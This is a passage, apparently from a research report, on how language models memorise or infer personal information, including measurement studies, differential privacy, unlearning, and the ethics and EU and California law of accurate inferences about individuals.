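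Other researchers compare models with and without a record, but usually to find out whether the record was in the training data. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) describes one such method, LiRA, which compares a record's score with its scores from reference models that did and did not train on it. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) studies models that fill gaps in series of measurements over time, and uses a separate reference model that has not memorised the data as a baseline. None of these papers measures how much of a language model's correct guess about a person depends on the model and how much depends on that person's data, as Jayaraman and Evans did for hospital records.

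### Facts about P in other people's records

The test depends on what counts as P's data. In a hospital database, it is one row. In text from the web, it can include what other people wrote, such as a blog post by P's sister about the diagnosis. If the developer removes only what P wrote, the model may still name multiple sclerosis 95% of the time, and the developer will wrongly classify a secret the model recited as an inference. The same error occurs if the developer deletes one report of Hanne Brock's bankruptcy but leaves the other copies in the training data.

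P's data therefore has to include everything about P, whoever wrote it. That is hard to collect because people often write "my brother" or a nickname instead of P's name. Every mention the developer misses makes a leak look more like an inference, so a developer who wants a good result has little reason to search thoroughly. A rule could require an independent evaluator to search instead.

Relatives' records are harder to deal with because they need not mention P. Suppose the record of Byron, Ada's son in the example by Tschantz and colleagues, shows a rare disease that people nearly always inherit from one parent. Ada then has about a 50% chance of carrying the gene, compared with perhaps one in 10,000 for a stranger. Removing her record doesn't change that 50%. Removing Byron's as well would lower it, but he may have been happy to share his diagnosis. Records of Ada's brothers, cousins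 and grandchildren also bear on her genes, and it is not obvious which of them to remove.

A workable rule might remove records that mention P and keep those that are only correlated with P. The conclusion about Ada would then count as an inference. She might find that unsatisfying, but a rule that also removed correlated records would let her veto the use of her son's medical history.

Close-knit groups can make a leak look like an inference even when every record names the person concerned. Suppose twelve people in a support group post under their own names, and each mentions that all twelve have the same illness. If the developer removes one member's posts at a time, the others' posts will still reveal that member's illness, so the developer will count twelve inferences, much as with the passengers on the quarantined ship. Removing every post that names the member would solve this case,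 but it would not help if the posts named only the group and a separate membership list named the people. The developer would then have to leave out the whole group's data at once and see whether the answer drops to the rate for the general public. As with relatives, somebody has to decide in advance which groups to test.

### Paying for the comparison

Testing 1,000 people separately, with five retrained models for each, would take 5,000 rounds of training. A developer can instead train twenty models, leaving a random half of the people out of each. Each person's data is then in about ten models and missing from about ten, so the same twenty models can be used to test everyone. Training twenty versions is easy for a simple dosing model but takes far too much computation for the largest language models.

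Some substitutes take less computing than retraining the full model, but each has a weakness. Fredrikson and colleagues compared patients inside the training data with patients outside it, which needs no retraining. That works if the two groups are otherwise alike, but people who never appear online differ in many ways from people who do. A developer can retrain a much smaller model instead, but it may memorise less than the one on sale. Researchers can also plant invented records in the training data of a test model, but this shows how the model treats planted records, not what it holds about P. *Hidden Risks of Jev* mentions Min-K% Prob, which measures the probability a model assigns to the least likely words in a passage. It needs no second model, but a passage full of stock phrases may score highly even if it wasn't in the training data.

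P can't run most of these checks, because only the developer has the training data and the means to retrain the model. If a rule requires complainants to prove that an answer was a leak, few complaints will succeed.

The test is easy to run when the information is in the context instead of the weights. Hanne Brock's practice can copy her calendar, replace each dialysis appointment with the word "busy", and have someone ask the assistant about Tuesday morning with each version. If the assistant mentions a hospital only when it has the original calendar, the practice has found a leak. The practice can repeat the comparison a hundred times in an afternoon without retraining the model.

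## Limiting what training leaves in the model about individuals

Suppose a language model has memorised Hanne Brock's home phone number from an old page of classified adverts, and gives it to anyone who types her name followed by "phone". Dwork and Naor's theorem is no excuse for this, because the model's usefulness does not depend on repeating the number. Hardly anyone uses a chatbot to get Brock's number, and a model that had never learned it would explain tax law just as well.

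Most private records that models repeat are like this, but perhaps not all. Separate theoretical work proves that, for some tasks, a model must memorise individual examples to be accurate.

### When accurate learning requires memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, starts from the fact that large datasets have a long tail of rare cases. A collection of animal photographs might include thousands of pigeons and one kiwi, labelled "bird". The pigeons don't help much with the kiwi, so a learner has to either memorise its label or ignore it. Memorising the label improves accuracy only if future users will submit a fair number of kiwis. The learner cannot tell from one photograph whether they will, so to be as accurate as possible it has to memorise the labels of both the rare cases that will come up again and those that almost never will.

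Feldman measures memorisation by applying the with-and-without test to a single example's label. To show how much avoiding memorisation raises the error rate, he takes 50,000 examples from 50,000 categories, where the second most common category is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their category. With ten equally common labels, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and one that doesn't fit the lone examples has an error rate of about 22%.

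Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) prove in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that on some tasks an accurate model must retain nearly everything in a large share of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task. This is stronger than showing that a model must retain labels, which may reveal little about anybody.

One of their tasks is a simplified version of predicting the next word. Each of many sources has its own random string of ones and zeros, and the learner sees the opening stretch of a string, cut off at a random point. Later it gets another opening stretch from the same source and has to predict the next bit. The new stretch could stop anywhere, so the learner needs to keep all of the old one. If the strings are 1,000 bits long, that is about 500 bits on average.

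Their other task is like diagnosing a disease from one earlier case. A vet's file on that case might record the dog's symptoms, the colour of its collar and its owner's phone number. A learner with no outside knowledge cannot tell which entries indicate the disease, so it does best to keep them all.

These results require that many examples be the only ones of their kind and that the model come close to the best accuracy possible with that amount of data. The proofs also assume that the categories are independent, so files on other diseases do not help the learner work out that collars are irrelevant. Brown, Bun and colleagues call this a significant simplification for natural language, though they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. It is unclear how far such theorems apply to typical datasets, according to a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization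 and the Granular Long-Tail*.

A model needs to memorise less when it has more data, because ten files on the same disease share symptoms but not phone numbers. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculate how quickly this need falls. For examples of 10,000 bits each, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, one of their problems requires about 10,000 bits of memorisation with one example and 1,000 with ten. The problem that resembles the vet's files requires about ten bits with five examples.

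Dwork and Naor's theorem rules out an absolute privacy guarantee but leaves relative ones, such as differential privacy, available. The memorisation theorems show that on these tasks a differentially private model cannot be as accurate as the best unrestricted one, because differential privacy restricts how much a model can retain about any one example. Collecting more data can reduce the loss of accuracy, but it doesn't make Dalenius's aim achievable.

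The theorem also covers only how much information the model contains, not whether anyone could extract it. But in separate experiments on artificial data, Brown, Bun and colleagues recovered more than 97% of the bits of the lone examples from simple models.

This gives the developer little defence for repeating Brock's number. The theorems count every correct prediction as useful, including the next digit of a private phone number, but a regulator could disagree. The learner in the proofs also has no outside knowledge, whereas a developer knows that phone numbers do not indicate diseases and can delete them before training. Feldman and colleagues themselves describe the personal addresses that other researchers extracted from ChatGPT as "not particularly relevant" to modelling language.

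The developer has a better case for keeping rare facts that people want, such as the year a small town's mayor took office. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them. A rule that made developers delete everything rare would therefore make models somewhat less useful.

### Measuring what models memorise about people

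Measuring memorisation requires knowing what text the training data contained and how often. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) therefore inserted the text themselves. They trained open models with 1 or 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. To some models' training data they added made-up biographies, such as that of Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix, and randomly chose whether each biography appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The biographies with zero copies show how often a model guesses correctly without having been trained on the text.

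When the training data contained sixteen copies of a biography, an attacker who had the rest of the biography could pick out a missing detail from the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens with close to 100% accuracy. An attacker with only the name did much worse.

Biographies inserted into the training data only once were hard to detect. Wei and colleagues tested several methods of telling inserted biographies from ones the model had never seen, and scored each method from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). On the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, the best score was 0.57 for biographies inserted once, 0.69 for four copies, 0.90 for 16 and 1.0 for 64.

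Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that much of what researchers report as leakage is good guessing. A model given the name Hanne Brock can produce hanne.brock@gmail.com without having seen the address.

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion weights, on email addresses and phone numbers from the models' public training data in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens that came before each detail, the largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. They then measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt. For email addresses, the prompt contained on average 90% of each address the model completed and 50% of each one it missed. Many of the phone numbers it completed differed by only a digit or two from a fax number or extension in the prompt.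 When they counted only prompts that contained less than half the answer, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language.

The studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Luo and colleagues did not sort the details by how many copies there were, and most people's phone numbers probably appear on only a few pages. Wei and colleagues also found that models memorised little of the text that appeared only once. Brock's bankruptcy, with a dozen copies, is closer to the sixteen-copy case. Larger models also memorise text from fewer copies, so low rates in models of up to 13 billion weights are weak evidence about the much larger models companies now sell.

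Researchers disagree about how to allow for guessing. Luo and colleagues set aside every prompt that resembles its answer, which removes lucky guesses but also any memorised address that resembles its owner's name. Wei and colleagues keep all the prompts and compare the result with that for biographies the model was not trained on. That seems the better test, although it requires training a model for the purpose. The rate of exact matches alone, such as the 13.6% that Subramani and colleagues found for Pythia-6.9b, does not separate memorisation from guessing.

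*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines fine-tuning, which Luo and colleagues did not study. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller collection, such as a hospital's records. The researchers split a collection in half, trained a model on each half, and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the same personal detail. Memorisation was greater with smaller collections and with longer training.

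Developers usually stop training when predictions on unseen text stop improving. This has prevented much of the memorisation, but it has given the least protection to rare details that nothing else in the text predicts. In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 training examples asked for an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the text. The model memorised these numbers more strongly than when it trained on the 20 examples alone. The other 1,980 examples kept improving its overall performance, so training continued, and each extra pass exposed it to the 20 numbers again. A phone number in a patient's file is similarly exposed, because the rest of the text doesn't predict it either.

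It can be hard to tell whether a model has memorised medical records. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model trained on coded hospital records. When they gave it basic demographic details such as age, its predictions of infectious disease scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.74 when they gave it the first 50 codes of a patient's record, leaving out any directly related to the disease.

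Some of that improvement comes from ordinary medical inference. In one case the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, which Tonekaboni and colleagues considered reasonable. They were more suspicious when it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and they marked the case for further testing. Heavy drinking causes falls, so the model may have inferred that too.

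### Filtering and deduplication

A developer can delete personal details before training. Software easily finds a phone number typed as digits. But Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, point out that people also spell numbers out in words, or write an email address as "first initial last name at gmail dot com".

Facts in ordinary prose are harder to find. In their main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob asks about custody of her children. A filter that searches for the word "divorce" would delete Alice's message but leave Bob's question, which reveals nearly as much.

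Deduplication removes repeated copies of the same text. The HUBBLE results suggest that this is worthwhile, since reducing sixteen copies to one would make most biographies hard to detect. But it catches only nearly identical text. When Wei and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of each biography instead of exact copies, attackers could still recover the details. With the larger model and the most repeated biographies, an attacker who had only a name did better when the model had been trained on reworded versions than on exact copies. If a dozen newspapers each wrote their own report of Brock's bankruptcy, deduplication would keep them all, and the model might learn the fact better than from a dozen identical reports.

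Wei and colleagues also recommend training on more text and putting sensitive text early in training. By the end of training, their smaller models showed no measurable memory of biographies that had appeared only in the first quarter. However, a developer who can identify sensitive text well enough to move it could usually delete it instead.

### Differentially private training

A developer can use differentially private training without identifying secrets. In ordinary training, the software takes a batch of passages and works out, for each one, how to change the weights so that the model predicts that passage better. It then applies the average of these changes. A passage with an unusual phone number may produce a large change, which is one way the number ends up in the model.

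The private version adds two steps. First, the software clips each passage's change, meaning that it limits the change's size. With a limit of 1, it scales a change of size 40 down to 1 and leaves a change of size 0.5 alone. Then it adds random noise to the sum of the changes, in proportion to the limit, so that the result reveals little about whether any one passage was in the batch. Patterns that occur in thousands of passages add up and stand out from the noise, but a detail found in only one passage usually doesn't. The developer calculates ε from the amount of noise, the share of the data in each batch and the number of batches.

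*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights that Google trained in this way from the start. Training used 100,000 batches of about 518,000 passages each. The guarantee has an ε of 2 and covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Including one such sequence can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most about 7.4, apart from the small allowance δ.

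That allowance, δ, is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It should be far less than one divided by the number of training sequences, but it is slightly more, since the 13 trillion tokens of training data are enough for about 12.7 billion sequences. This weakness is probably more theoretical than practical, because noisy training does not work by publishing a random passage in full.

Sinha and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and comparing its continuation with the next 50. They found no matches, even when they allowed differences of up to 10%. All the Gemma models Google had trained without differential privacy repeated some of their training text.

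The protection made the model considerably worse. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had VaultGemma and other models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each statement against Wikipedia. Their results are in the last two rows of the table, and the other rows come from Sinha and colleagues. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019.

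| Share correct | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B (no differential privacy) | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Statements in articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Statements in articles about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

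VaultGemma loses the largest share of its score on trivia, which fits Feldman's account, since trivia depends on rare facts. Gemma 3 was also trained with newer methods, so privacy may not explain the whole difference. But Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data as VaultGemma and has about twice as many weights, also got about half of its statements right in both kinds of article.

Ramesh and colleagues found that private models produce more falsehoods, rather than just omitting the rare facts they failed to learn. The noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. A model that never learned what happened to Brock's practice might therefore produce a made-up account of it.

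Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a fact must appear for a model to learn it. They trained small GPT-2 models for 15 passes over made-up facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, a model that had already learned English recalled facts that appeared once per pass. At an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even after 900 appearances. VaultGemma answers some trivia questions with an ε of only 2, probably because its batches are so large, so these thresholds don't apply directly to it. They do suggest that a hospital with a small dataset would find private training difficult.

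Many developers might prefer to use differential privacy only for fine-tuning, which takes much less compute. Sinha and colleagues warn that this protects only the fine-tuning data, and that anything memorised earlier remains in the model.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a different way to limit memorisation during fine-tuning. They train a reference model on half of the collection, then train the model they intend to release on the other half, penalising it whenever it gives a word a higher probability than the reference model does. The penalty has little effect on a fact about medicine that is in both halves, but it suppresses a phone number that is in only one. In the experiment with the 20 favourite numbers, this brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with almost no loss of accuracy. On their other data, differential privacy reached that level only by losing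 most of what fine-tuning had gained. The penalty has no mathematical guarantee, and they did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it.

### One person, many documents

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of text, but a person may appear in many sequences. If a dozen reports of Brock's bankruptcy fall in a dozen sequences, the combined ε is 24, and the guarantee allows them to multiply a probability by about 26 billion, which is effectively no limit. A single report can also count several times, because Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately under the guarantee.

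The actual leak may be far smaller than the guarantee allows, but the memorisation test cannot show whether it is. The test was designed to detect passages that the model repeats almost word for word, and a model could learn that Brock went bankrupt from twelve differently worded reports and repeat none of them.

Brown, Lee and colleagues show that protecting everything a person wrote is not enough, because other people write about that person too. If the developer leaves out every conversation Alice took part in, the training data can still include Bob's message telling Charlie about her divorce. They also found an email in which an employee of the energy company Enron gave a colleague his wife's social security number. The wife had written nothing, so a guarantee covering each writer's own text would not cover her.

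A guarantee could instead cover each secret, wherever it appears. The developer would then have to find every passage that reveals Alice's divorce, and differential privacy is attractive largely because it avoids that kind of search. The number of people who know a secret is also a poor guide to how private it is. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for a year before publishing anything. Differential privacy would have given that secret very little protection because so many people's messages contained it.

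Brown, Lee and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people intended for the public. That would keep Alice's messages out of the training data, but it would not help Brock, because the local paper intended its report of her bankruptcy for the public.

### Unlearning

A person may invoke a legal right to erasure long after training has finished. Retraining a large model for each request would be far too expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning methods, which adjust a finished model to remove the effect of particular text.

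Wei and colleagues tested three such methods on their larger model trained on 500 billion tokens. They took the biographies that the model had seen 256 times and tried to make it forget half of them while keeping the rest. A method succeeded if the model then did no better on the first half than a model that had never seen any of the biographies, and as well as before on the second half. All three methods failed because, as they erased the targeted biographies, they also made the model worse on the ones it was supposed to keep and on biographies it had never seen. The methods seem to have weakened the model's handling of biographies in general, which would make them poorly suited to removing information about one person.

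Even a perfect unlearning method would only match retraining without the text, so the developer would still have to find every mention of the person.

Perfect unlearning would also leave inferences intact. For P, the colleague with blurred vision, the developer should aim for the 30% rate of the model trained without P's data, so a man who describes P's symptoms would still get the right diagnosis about three times in ten. An unusually low rate, such as zero, would also single P out. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues allow for the same problem in their measurements, because a defence can overcorrect until a model assigns its training secrets a lower probability than secrets it has never seen, and an attacker can look for that instead.

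## Deciding which accurate inferences can be ruled out

A model trained on no information about P can still suggest that P has multiple sclerosis when a colleague describes P's symptoms. Dwork and Naor's theorem means that no useful system can prevent every disclosure about every person. Whether anyone may forbid particular conclusions, even accurate ones, is a question of ethics and law that people debated well before chatbots existed.

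### A pregnancy guessed from shopping

In 2012 the journalist Charles Duhigg reported in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* that the American retailer Target had a statistical model for spotting pregnant customers. Its analysts had studied women who shared their due dates by joining the shop's baby registry. These women tended to buy unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and supplements such as zinc and magnesium in the first twenty weeks. The model gave each shopper a pregnancy score based on about 25 products. In Duhigg's best-known anecdote, a father complained that Target was sending baby coupons to his daughter, who was still at school, and later apologised because she was pregnant. Critics have doubted the anecdote, but the ethical question doesn't depend on it.

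Suppose a shop uses a model like this to guess, correctly, that Hanne Brock is pregnant. She has told nobody. The shop made the guess from the purchases on her loyalty card. It posts nappy coupons to her home, and her partner opens the envelope. The guess is an inference because the model learned the pattern from other women and would have given her the same score if its training data had never included her.

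### Whether an accurate guess takes anything from her

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *The Right to Privacy* (1975) that nobody has a right that others not know a particular fact. A person can complain only about how someone found it out, for example by reading her diary or listening through her wall. The shop did nothing like that, since Brock handed over her purchases and other women supplied the pattern. Some supporters of differential privacy have reasoned similarly. Wang and colleagues quote an early statement that even retreating to a "high mountaintop cave" would not give you true control over what other people's records reveal about you.

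This view doesn't restrict ordinary thought, which is a large point in its favour. A midwife standing behind Brock in the queue might notice the lotion and zinc tablets and reach the same conclusion, and it would be odd to accuse her of wrongdoing.

Wang and colleagues reply that the organisation holding the records does have control, because it decides what to release. They add that an accurate conclusion can hurt someone whichever records it came from. In their example, 99 of the 100 women from one postcode in a hospital's database have HIV. If the hospital deletes Alice's record, a reader who knows she lives in that postcode will still be almost certain that she has HIV.

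So the shop can fairly answer that it stole nothing, but that answers only one possible complaint. The midwife also reached her guess by legitimate means, but she would still wrong Brock by announcing it to the queue.

### Other people's disclosures

Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, in *Privacy Dependencies* (2020), sort the ways in which one person's disclosures expose another. Some depend on social ties, as when Brock's sister posts a picture of the scan. Others depend on similarity, as in the shopping case, where women who gave the shop their due dates exposed everyone who shops as they did. Exposure can also depend on difference. If every other woman in an office mentions that she isn't pregnant, Brock's silence begins to stand out. Their analysis explains why asking for Brock's consent to join the registry would achieve so little. Even if she refuses, data from the thousands of other women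 who have already agreed can expose her.

Rainer Mühlhoff bases an account of wrongdoing on the same observation in *Predictive Privacy* (2021). He argues that someone violates a person's predictive privacy by using many other people's data to predict sensitive information about that person, against their will or without their knowledge, if the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. This definition covers the coupons in Brock's post, even though the guess was right. It probably wouldn't cover using the scores only to forecast next month's nappy sales. Taken literally, though, the definition also covers a surprise coupon that Brock is glad to have, because saving money affects her well-being too.

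For Mühlhoff, the violation requires that somebody act on the prediction, but Lauritz Munch does not require this. In *Privacy Rights and "Naked" Statistical Evidence* (2021), he argues that looking into someone's safe with an X-ray device is not necessarily morally different from using a predictive model to work out what is inside, if the evidence is about equally strong. If scanning Brock's bathroom bin for a pregnancy test would violate her rights, then calculating an equally reliable score might too, even if the shop never sent a coupon.

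The midwife is a difficulty for this position because her evidence could be as good as the shop's. But she could hardly help noticing, whereas the shop employed statisticians to find out. That difference seems to matter more than the strength of the evidence, and it suggests a rule that forbids deliberately searching for a secret but allows passing thoughts. Such a rule has a practical justification even if a guess can hurt someone only when it is used, because thieves can steal a stored score, and the police can demand it where abortion is a crime.

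### Asking for reasons

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that organisations should have to justify an inference before drawing it if it damages privacy or reputation, or if it is hard to verify but used in important decisions. The shop would have to explain why buying lotion is an acceptable basis for inferring pregnancy, why it needs that inference to choose coupons, and how reliable its method is. Brock could then challenge the explanation.

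A correct guess helps the shop only with the question about reliability. The shop could have an excellent model and still fail to show that it had a good enough reason to know. The proposal therefore allows accurate inferences to be forbidden, but somebody still has to decide which reasons are good enough.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is one way to decide which accurate inferences can be ruled out. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) explains that using the theory means judging a flow of information by the norms of the setting it belongs to. The judgment takes into account who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as medical confidentiality.

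Suppose a pharmacist guesses from Brock's basket that she is pregnant, and quietly warns her that the painkiller she picked up could harm the baby. People expect pharmacists to do this, and the information goes only to Brock. The shop's envelope reveals the same fact to her partner without a comparable justification. We can distinguish these cases using contextual integrity, but not using a test based only on accuracy or on whose data produced the guess.

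The theory is less helpful for new practices. People have firm expectations of pharmacists but hardly any of loyalty-card software, and if every shop began scoring its customers, shoppers might come to expect it without having approved of it. Whether drawing a conclusion counts as a flow of information is also debatable, since nobody told the shop about the pregnancy.

Contextual integrity does explain what is wrong with some long chains of events. KC and colleagues describe X, a cancer survivor in a country where the law lets X keep an old diagnosis from insurers. X tells a chatbot that has its memory feature switched on about being afraid the cancer will return. Later X asks the same chatbot for help with an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot,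 rates X as a higher risk.

KC and colleagues argue that each step is lawful and that a reviewer of any single step would find nothing wrong. The sequence as a whole caused the harm by moving something X said in confidence into a setting where it counted against X. As in the height example, neither piece of information was revealing alone, but here the chatbot company had both what X confided and the form in its own system, and could have kept them apart.

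### Identifiable to whom?

European law contains little that resembles Dalenius's aim. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether a person is identifiable, regulators consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. This wording excludes far-fetched auxiliary information. The clerk's string in Dwork and Naor's proof makes the ministry's table personal data only if somebody is reasonably likely to have the string.

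The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies this test to AI models. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant for every person in the training set, not just on average. Regulators should consider what else a user might know, what it would cost to find out more, and what technology is available. They may accept less resistance to attack in a model that only a company's employees can use than in one open to the public. A model designed to supply facts about people in its training data cannot count as anonymous.

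A model that fails the test can still be legal, but the GDPR applies to it, so the developer needs a legal basis, such as "legitimate interests". To rely on that basis, a developer must have a lawful and specific interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The EDPB tells regulators to consider what those people could reasonably expect, including whether they knew the information was online.

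The anonymity test also doesn't cover people outside the training set. The EDPB observes that developers often design models to draw conclusions about such people. P's colleague could therefore learn from a perfectly anonymous model that P may have multiple sclerosis. The GDPR can still apply to that conversation, because the colleague has typed in P's symptoms and the regulation covers personal data that a company handles while running a model.

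An older standard came closer to an absolute guarantee. In 2014 the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, listed three risks in supposedly anonymous data: someone might single out a person's record, link two records about the same person, or deduce a fact about somebody "with significant probability". Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer, in *Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques*, object that a general ban on deduction would allow only useless datasets, since people use data to deduce things. Their argument is informal, but its conclusion is close to what Dwork and Naor proved. The EDPB still refers to the list, but data that fails one of its criteria gets a thorough evaluation rather than automatic rejection.

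Acs and colleagues would instead ask whether an inference rests on a few people's records or on a large population's, and whether it could lead to discrimination or serious harm. They check the first by repeating the prediction without the person's record, much like the with-and-without test for leaks. The shop's guess rests on a population, which counts in its favour, but some employers discriminate against pregnant women, so the guess could also cause harm. Acs and colleagues admit that judging harm is partly subjective, and suggest that an ethics committee should review releases. There is also no natural threshold for how large the population must be. They note that whether a conclusion about everyone in a building is acceptable depends on how many people live there.

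In September 2025 the EU's highest court confirmed that the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for another. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Press Release No 107/25* (2025), such data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person", because the codes may prevent the recipient from identifying anybody. The agency itself could identify the writers, so it had to tell them who would receive their comments, even if Deloitte couldn't identify them.

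Chiara (2025) calls the ruling relative in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*. "Relative" means something different here than in differential privacy, because the Court compares what different holders of the same data can do with it.

A standard of this kind is achievable, but it shifts as technology improves. Agents like the one Lermen and colleagues built make identification realistic where it would once have taken too much work. Forum posts that were anonymous to the company holding them in 2020 may be personal data in 2026, even if the text is unchanged.

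### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a relative test to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of its Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The data protection authorities objected, and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, head of the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, argued that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

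The member states have rejected the change. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a compromise text of 21 May deleted it. Member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the current definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes.

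The proposal could still return. As of 22 October, negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had agreed its position. In *Ranking*, the campaign group noyb counted over 1,000 amendments in Parliament to the package's privacy rules. For a company running a model, the outcome may matter less than the dispute suggests, because under the Court's 2025 ruling, whether a person is identifiable already depends on who holds the data.

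### Sensitive facts that follow by deduction

The GDPR bars organisations from using data that reveal certain sensitive matters, including health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The Court of Justice has interpreted this rule to cover sensitive facts that a reader has to infer from the data.

The leading case came from Lithuania, where an anti-corruption law made people who received public funds declare their interests, including details of a spouse or partner. The authorities published the declarations online. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* recounts that they penalised one man for not filing one. The Court ruled in August 2022 that a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation through an "intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction", a phrase quoted in Mason Hayes & Curran's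 *Publication of public sector workers sensitive data*. The name therefore received the same protection as an explicit statement of the person's orientation.

In the 2024 Lindenapotheke case, the Court applied this reasoning to online orders for medicines that only pharmacies may sell. A customer's name, address and order count as health data even when the medicine needs no prescription. The law firm FGvW notes in *Data protection and competition law* that the link between the customer and the medicine need not be an "absolute certainty". According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR*, the rule applies whether or not the inference is accurate, and it can protect a relative for whom the customer is buying.

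Under these rulings, the shop creates information about Brock's health when it calculates a pregnancy score, and it would probably need her explicit consent to do so. It is less clear whether a list of her purchases, with lotion and zinc tablets among the groceries, is health data before anyone calculates a score from it.

Dwork and Naor's theorem is a reason not to extend the rule indefinitely. With the right outside fact, almost any informative statistic can reveal somebody's illness, so a rule covering everything that might reveal a sensitive fact to someone would cover nearly all useful data. The Court has so far dealt with deductions that ordinary people actually make, from a husband's name or a box of medicine. A regulator writing a withholding requirement would be wise to limit it to similar deductions.

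### Erasing records and erasing conclusions

The GDPR's right to erasure lets a person require an organisation to delete data about them in certain circumstances, for instance when it obtained the data unlawfully or no longer needs it. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. KC and colleagues point out that the right is hard to apply to a model's weights, which contain no separate record to find and delete, and that current unlearning methods don't solve the problem. It is easier to apply to a chatbot's memory feature, because a user can open the memory and remove an entry.

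The Court of Justice considered a related problem with search engines in 2014. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, objected that searches for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about a forced sale of property to recover his debts. The Court held that Google could be required to remove such links from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper lawfully kept the notices online. Brock might similarly ask a chatbot company to keep its model from mentioning her old bankruptcy when a stranger asks about her. The company could try to do that without finding every trace of the story in the model's weights.

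Erasure offers less protection against inferences. Brock can ask the shop to delete her pregnancy score, but the shop's model can produce a new one from her next purchases. She would do better to object to direct marketing, which the GDPR lets anyone do at any time. That right covers profiling for marketing, so the shop would have to stop scoring her for coupons. It can do this by leaving her out when it runs the model.

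Wachter and Mittelstadt made their proposal partly because people generally have weaker rights over conclusions drawn about them than over the data they supplied. In a 2014 case they discuss, about residence permits, the Court held that an official's legal analysis of an application was not itself personal data. The applicants could see the facts about themselves in the file, but they had no right under data protection law to see the reasoning.

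California's Consumer Privacy Act covers inferences more directly, because it defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other personal information to build a profile of a consumer. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers may ask to see these inferences, even those drawn from public sources, though the business need not reveal its trade secrets. Brock could therefore find out her score. It is more doubtful that she could make the shop delete it, because the right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and the shop calculated the score itself.

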